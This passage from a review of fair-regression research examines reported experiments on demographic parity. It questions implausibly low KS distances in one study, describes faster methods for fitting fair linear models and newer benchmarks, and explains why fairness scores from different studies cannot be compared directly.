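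The tuning rule adds to this difficulty. The barycenter correction has no fairness weight to tune, because it always aims at exact parity. Its competitors have such weights, but the paper does not report how they were set. If the same rule was used for them, it excluded their fairest settings whenever those raised the error by more than 10%. The penalty of Berk and colleagues is also at a disadvantage because it compares people with similar outcomes and was not designed to minimise the KS distance.

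The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of fairness method in several cases. On the NLSY, kernel regression with the constraint of Oneto and colleagues had an error of 0.066 and a KS distance of 0.06, which made it fairer than the linear model with the barycenter correction, at a third of the error. On Student Performance, the corrected forest had an error of 4.18 and a KS distance of 0.02, against 4.77 and 0.50 for uncorrected linear regression. An employer who replaces a poor model with a good one may therefore be able to impose parity and still have a lower error than before.

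### KS distances that are too small

Some of these KS distances are lower than chance should allow. Even if two groups have exactly the same distribution of predictions, random samples from them will differ a little. For samples of $n_1$ and $n_2$ people, the expected KS distance is about

$$0.87\sqrt{\frac1{n_1}+\frac1{n_2}}.$$

For a fixed number of test examples, this is smallest when the two groups are the same size. The table compares it with the reported results for the barycenter correction.

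| Data set | Test records | Expected KS under perfect parity | Reported KS (linear, kernel, forest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 598 | 0.07 | 0.12, 0.09, 0.08 |
| Law School | 6,195 | at least 0.02 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |
| Genoa | 1,500 | at least 0.04 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 |
| Student Performance | 195 | at least 0.12 | 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 |

The values for Communities and Crime are plausible and suggest that the corrected predictions were about as close to parity as a test of that size can detect. However, those for Student Performance are implausibly low. With 97 pupils in each group, a KS distance of 0.02 means that the numbers of boys and girls with predictions below any given threshold differ by at most two. Even if the predictions had the same distribution in both groups, the chance of this in a single split would be about one in 100 billion, and 0.02 is the average over 30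 splits. Estimating the ranks from the training pupils should have raised the expected value further, to about 0.17.

A constant prediction would have a KS distance of zero, but the corrected forest was more accurate than ordinary linear regression, so it was far from constant. The ranks may instead have come from the test pupils' own features, which the method would permit because ranks do not require outcomes. This would bring the KS distance close to zero, but the paper describes no such step. Ranking by those features would also not explain the scores of 0.07 for the reduction and 0.09 for the fair forests on the same pupils, since neither method matches ranks.

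The spread across splits is also hard to explain. The reported standard deviations are about a tenth of the average in almost every cell, for large and small data sets alike. With normally distributed errors, the mean squared error should vary by roughly 10% between test sets of 195 pupils, but by only about 2% between test sets of 6,195 law students.

The second is the increase in error from enforcing parity on Law School. The uncorrected forest had a KS distance of only 0.11. If its predictions are roughly bell-shaped, the two groups' averages differ by about 0.28 standard deviations. Even if the standard deviation were 0.2, which is high for predictions between 0 and 1, closing that gap should add less than 0.001 to the squared error, but the reported increase is 0.018.

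Chzhen and colleagues do not discuss sampling noise in their experiments, and their description of the tests does not explain these figures. The ranking of the methods may still be right, since the barycenter is the only one designed for exact parity. But the KS distances of 0.01 to 0.04 are not a sensible target for new methods tested on these data.

### Faster fitting for linear models

The reduction is still the usual baseline for methods that enforce fairness during fitting. In *Fair and Accurate Regression*, Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk (2024) compared it with their own method for linear models that do not need the sensitive attribute at prediction time.

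Demographic parity is awkward to impose on a linear model because it depends on how many people's predictions are above a given threshold, and these counts jump as the coefficients change. Deza and colleagues use a variable that is 0 or 1 to record whether each prediction is above the threshold. Finding the best model is then NP-hard even for a single threshold, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time.

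A standard way around such problems is to let the variables take fractional values. In the simplest version, the solver can set every variable to one half, so that half of each group appears to be above every threshold, and the solution is ordinary regression. Deza and colleagues link the variables to the squared error so that setting one to one half reduces accuracy. The resulting problem is convex and takes seconds to solve. Coordinate descent can then improve the solution by adjusting one coefficient at a time, using exact counts.

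The first tests used artificial data with at most 100 people, which made it possible to also run an exact search for up to an hour. On average, the exact search came within 4.9% of the best value still possible. Coordinate descent came within 15.1% in about two seconds, and the convex problem alone came within 29.8% in a quarter of a second.

For real data, they used Communities and Crime, Law School and a sample of 2,000 law students, with half of each for training and half for testing. The new method was competitive with the reduction in the balance between error and fairness on the test data. Its advantage was clearest on Communities and Crime and smaller on Law School. It was much faster throughout:

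| Average training time (seconds) | Reduction | Convex problem | With coordinate descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 191 | 4.9 | – |
| Law School, 2,000 students | 136 | 3.9 | 45 |
| Law School, all students | 1,417 | 56 | 628 |

In the convex problem, tightening the constraint no longer changes the model below a certain level of disparity, which was about 0.07 on the artificial data. On Law School, coordinate descent reached disparities below the convex problem's limit and was also more accurate at the same level of fairness.

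Deza and colleagues also found that the reduction's randomised predictors combined accurate but less fair models, drawn often, with fair but inaccurate ones, drawn rarely. Their own method gives a single fixed model, which is easier to defend in a legal setting.

### Continuous attributes and 21 new tasks

Petrulionyte and colleagues built a larger benchmark in 2026 to test mean parity when the sensitive attribute consists of several continuous numbers. Before training any fairness method, they used fixed rules to narrow 105 public regression tasks to 21. Each task needed at least 5,000 usable records after some were set aside to build the benchmark. A reference model had to explain at least 10% of the variance in the outcome, and the sensitive attributes had to explain at least 10% of the variance in the model's predictions. Removing that part of the predictions had to raise the error by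 at least 2% of the outcome's variance.

In each task, Petrulionyte and colleagues chose 3 to 20 numeric features to treat as sensitive, although these features are not sensitive in reality. The chosen features were related to the outcome and had proxies among the remaining features. The benchmark therefore tests how methods perform when fairness and accuracy conflict. It cannot show how often they conflict in practice, because the selection rules removed the tasks in which they don't.

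They ran every method on every task with 11 random seeds, for 231 runs in all, and set tight, medium and loose limits on the variance of the conditional average. In each run, the winner was the method with the lowest test error among those that met the limit on the validation data. Their variant that differentiates through the training steps won most often at all three limits. Their variant with the explicit gradient came second at the tight and loose limits, and a version of Jiang and colleagues' kernel smoothing narrowly came second at the medium limit.

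Both new variants used only half of the training outcomes, while their competitors used all of them, which makes their success more impressive. But a count of wins doesn't show how large each win was or whether the winner still met the fairness limit on the test data.

The same researchers also tested the methods on Communities and Crime with real demographic attributes, describing each community by ten percentages instead of splitting the communities into two groups. They predicted crime from 72 other features and repeated the test with five random splits. The results were less favorable to the new methods. Both did well over most of the range, but so did the 2017 linear HSIC penalty of Pérez-Suay and colleagues, which has a closed-form solution. The full search took 0.58 seconds for the HSIC penalty, 9.4 seconds for the variant with the explicit gradient, 47 seconds for the other variant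 and 111 seconds for kernel smoothing.

Petrulionyte and colleagues compared their variants with kernel smoothing in more detail. When the test gave fairness a moderate weight, the variant with the explicit gradient had lower error and smaller disparity than kernel smoothing on average, and a better combined score in all five splits. When fairness had no weight, kernel smoothing was slightly more accurate. When fairness had a very large weight, the variant that had won most often in the 21 tasks did worse than kernel smoothing in every split. They treat these results cautiously because the five splits reuse the same 1,994 communities, and even five wins out of five would give a p-value of 0.0625.

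Neither they nor Deza and colleagues included the barycenter correction. The correction has no groups to match when there are ten continuous attributes, and it would need the attributes at prediction time, which Petrulionyte and colleagues forbid.

### Incomes in California

In an October 2026 study, Wang and colleagues used ACS data, a large modern data set, to test their caps on the Wasserstein distance. They used a boosted tree model to predict the logarithm of income from nine features, including age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. Race was not a feature, but the correction used it to define the groups. They trained the model on 40% of the records, fitted the correction on another 30%, and tested it on the rest.

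Before the correction, the model explained 58.2% of the variance in log income, and the average gap between White and non-White adults at the same rank was 0.19 on the log scale, a difference in income of about 20%. Aiming for exact parity reduced the gap by more than 90% and lowered the explained variance by only 0.8 percentage points.

With a cap at about half the original gap, the model regained 61% of that loss. The theory of partial parity predicts about 75%, because halving the gap should reduce accuracy by a quarter as much as closing it. Part of the shortfall arises because the correction converts predictions to estimated ranks and back, which loses some accuracy even when the salaries barely move. Wang and colleagues skip this step when no correction is needed. Excluding this one-off loss, the model regained about 69%. In their simulations, which average over 50 samples, halving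 the gap did reduce accuracy by about a quarter as much as closing it.

A second analysis compared White, Black and Asian adults. White adults made up about three quarters of the sample, but the largest gap was between Black and Asian adults at every cap. An audit that compared each minority only with the White majority would have missed it. Aiming for exact parity reduced this gap from 0.28 to 0.08 on the test data and lowered the variance explained by one percentage point. The gap did not reach zero because the correction came from a different sample than the test data.

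The study uses a single random split, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary from split to split. It also ignores the survey's weights and treats codes for categories such as occupation as if they were quantities.

Parity was far cheaper here than on Communities and Crime. For White and non-White adults, the mean squared error rose by about 2%, whereas the corrected forest's error on Communities and Crime rose by 65%. The formula for the cost of parity shows why. With two groups, the relative increase over the best predictor is

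$$\frac{p_Ap_B\,W_2^2(\nu_A,\nu_B)}{\text{mean squared error}},$$

so it depends on how large the gap between the groups is compared with the model's typical error. Individual incomes are hard to predict, and the gap between the groups is small beside the errors that the model makes anyway. In Communities and Crime, the difference of 0.22 between the group averages is larger than the forest's typical error of 0.14. A percentage increase in error therefore says as much about the data as about the method.

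### Why the scores are hard to compare

Three of these studies used Communities and Crime, and no two of their results can go in the same table:

| | Chzhen and colleagues | Deza and colleagues | Petrulionyte and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive attribute | Two groups | Two groups | Ten percentages |
| Measure of unfairness | Largest gap between the groups (KS) | Largest gap between one group and everyone | Variance of the conditional average |
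| Model | Linear, kernel and forest | Linear | Neural network |
| Test data | 30%, 30 splits | 50%, 10 splits | 20%, 5 splits |
| Barycenter included | Yes | No | No |

Some disparity measures are easy to convert into one another. If a group makes up a share $p$ of the population, the largest gap between its distribution and the whole population's is $1-p$ times the KS distance between the two groups. With equally large groups, a disparity of 0.05 as Deza and colleagues measure it is 0.10 as Chzhen and colleagues measure it. The KS distance cannot be converted into the variance of the conditional average, which reflects only the groups' averages.

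Measures meant to capture the same requirement can disagree. In *On the Consistency of Fairness Measurement Methods for Regression Tasks*, Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2024) trained 22 models on each of three data sets: Law School, Communities and Crime, and a set of insurance costs with gender as the attribute. They scored every model with four measures of demographic parity and calculated how strongly the measures correlated across models.

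| Correlation with the KS distance | Law School | Communities and Crime | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap on a grid of thresholds | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Rényi maximal correlation | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Density ratio | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The measure on a grid comes from Agarwal and colleagues. With two groups, it is nearly a fixed multiple of the KS distance, so their agreement is expected. The Rényi measure is the highest correlation possible between any transformation of the predictions and any transformation of the attribute. The density-ratio measure uses trained classifiers to estimate how much the predictions reveal about the group. On the insurance data, the correlation between the Rényi and density-ratio measures was only 0.25, which was not statistically significant.

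Measures of equalised odds agreed less closely. Almajed and colleagues compared two of them and found a correlation of 0.83 on Law School, 0.50 on Communities and Crime, and −0.31 on the insurance data, where it was again not significant. The two measures can therefore rank the same pair of models in opposite orders of fairness.

Almajed and colleagues leave the reasons for future work. The models may have differed so little in fairness on the insurance data that the scores reflected mostly estimation error. The study also covers ordinary models, such as forests and neural networks. Agreement could be weaker among models trained for fairness, because a method that minimises one measure may leave the others unchanged. Almajed and colleagues advise researchers to report several measures, which would at least reveal such cases.

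The barycenter correction is "aware", meaning it uses the sensitive attribute when it predicts, while the models of Deza and colleagues and of Petrulionyte and colleagues are "unaware". If an aware method beats an unaware one, the extra information may be the reason, rather than a better algorithm. The aware method's score is also irrelevant to an insurer that may not use sex as an input, because the insurer can't use that method.

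Dividing communities into those with many and few Black residents treats a community just above the cutoff the same as one far above it, and it hides differences among the other residents. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) warn that a two-group format tends to underestimate bias against particular subgroups. For example, an analysis of White and non-White adults misses the gap between Black and Asian adults in California because it puts both in the same group.

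Communities and Crime combines the 1990 US census with crime figures from 1995, and the Law School study appeared in 1998. Both datasets are old but still useful for checking that an algorithm works. They give little evidence of how large the gaps between groups are today, and the accuracy lost by enforcing parity depends on those gaps.

When tuning, Chzhen and colleagues allowed 10% more error and chose the fairest model, while Petrulionyte and colleagues set a limit on unfairness and chose the most accurate model. Deza and colleagues trained one model for each of a series of limits and drew the whole curve. The first approach favours methods that are fair at every setting, and the second favours methods whose unfairness can be set exactly to the limit. Drawing the whole curve avoids both biases, provided that each method gets a similar number of attempts. Petrulionyte and colleagues kept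 this number equal by fitting 32 models per method in each split of Communities and Crime.

All these tests measure error against the recorded outcome, so a method that corrects for discrimination in that outcome looks less accurate. Defrance and colleagues avoid this by using a data set of 856 pupils with two sets of labels. They train classifiers on people's guesses about how the pupils would do, which are probably biased, and measure accuracy against how the pupils actually did. Such data are rare even for classification, and none of the regression tests described here uses them.

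A general benchmark could settle some of these differences by running all methods under the same conditions. ABCFair does this for ten methods and seven definitions of fairness, and it lets users choose how to define the groups. But it covers only yes/no outcomes. Its five ACS tasks, with between 0.6 and 3.2 million records each, include income and travel time, but it reduces both to whether a person is above a threshold. ABCFair also assesses the probabilities behind the decisions, but only by comparing their averages across groups.
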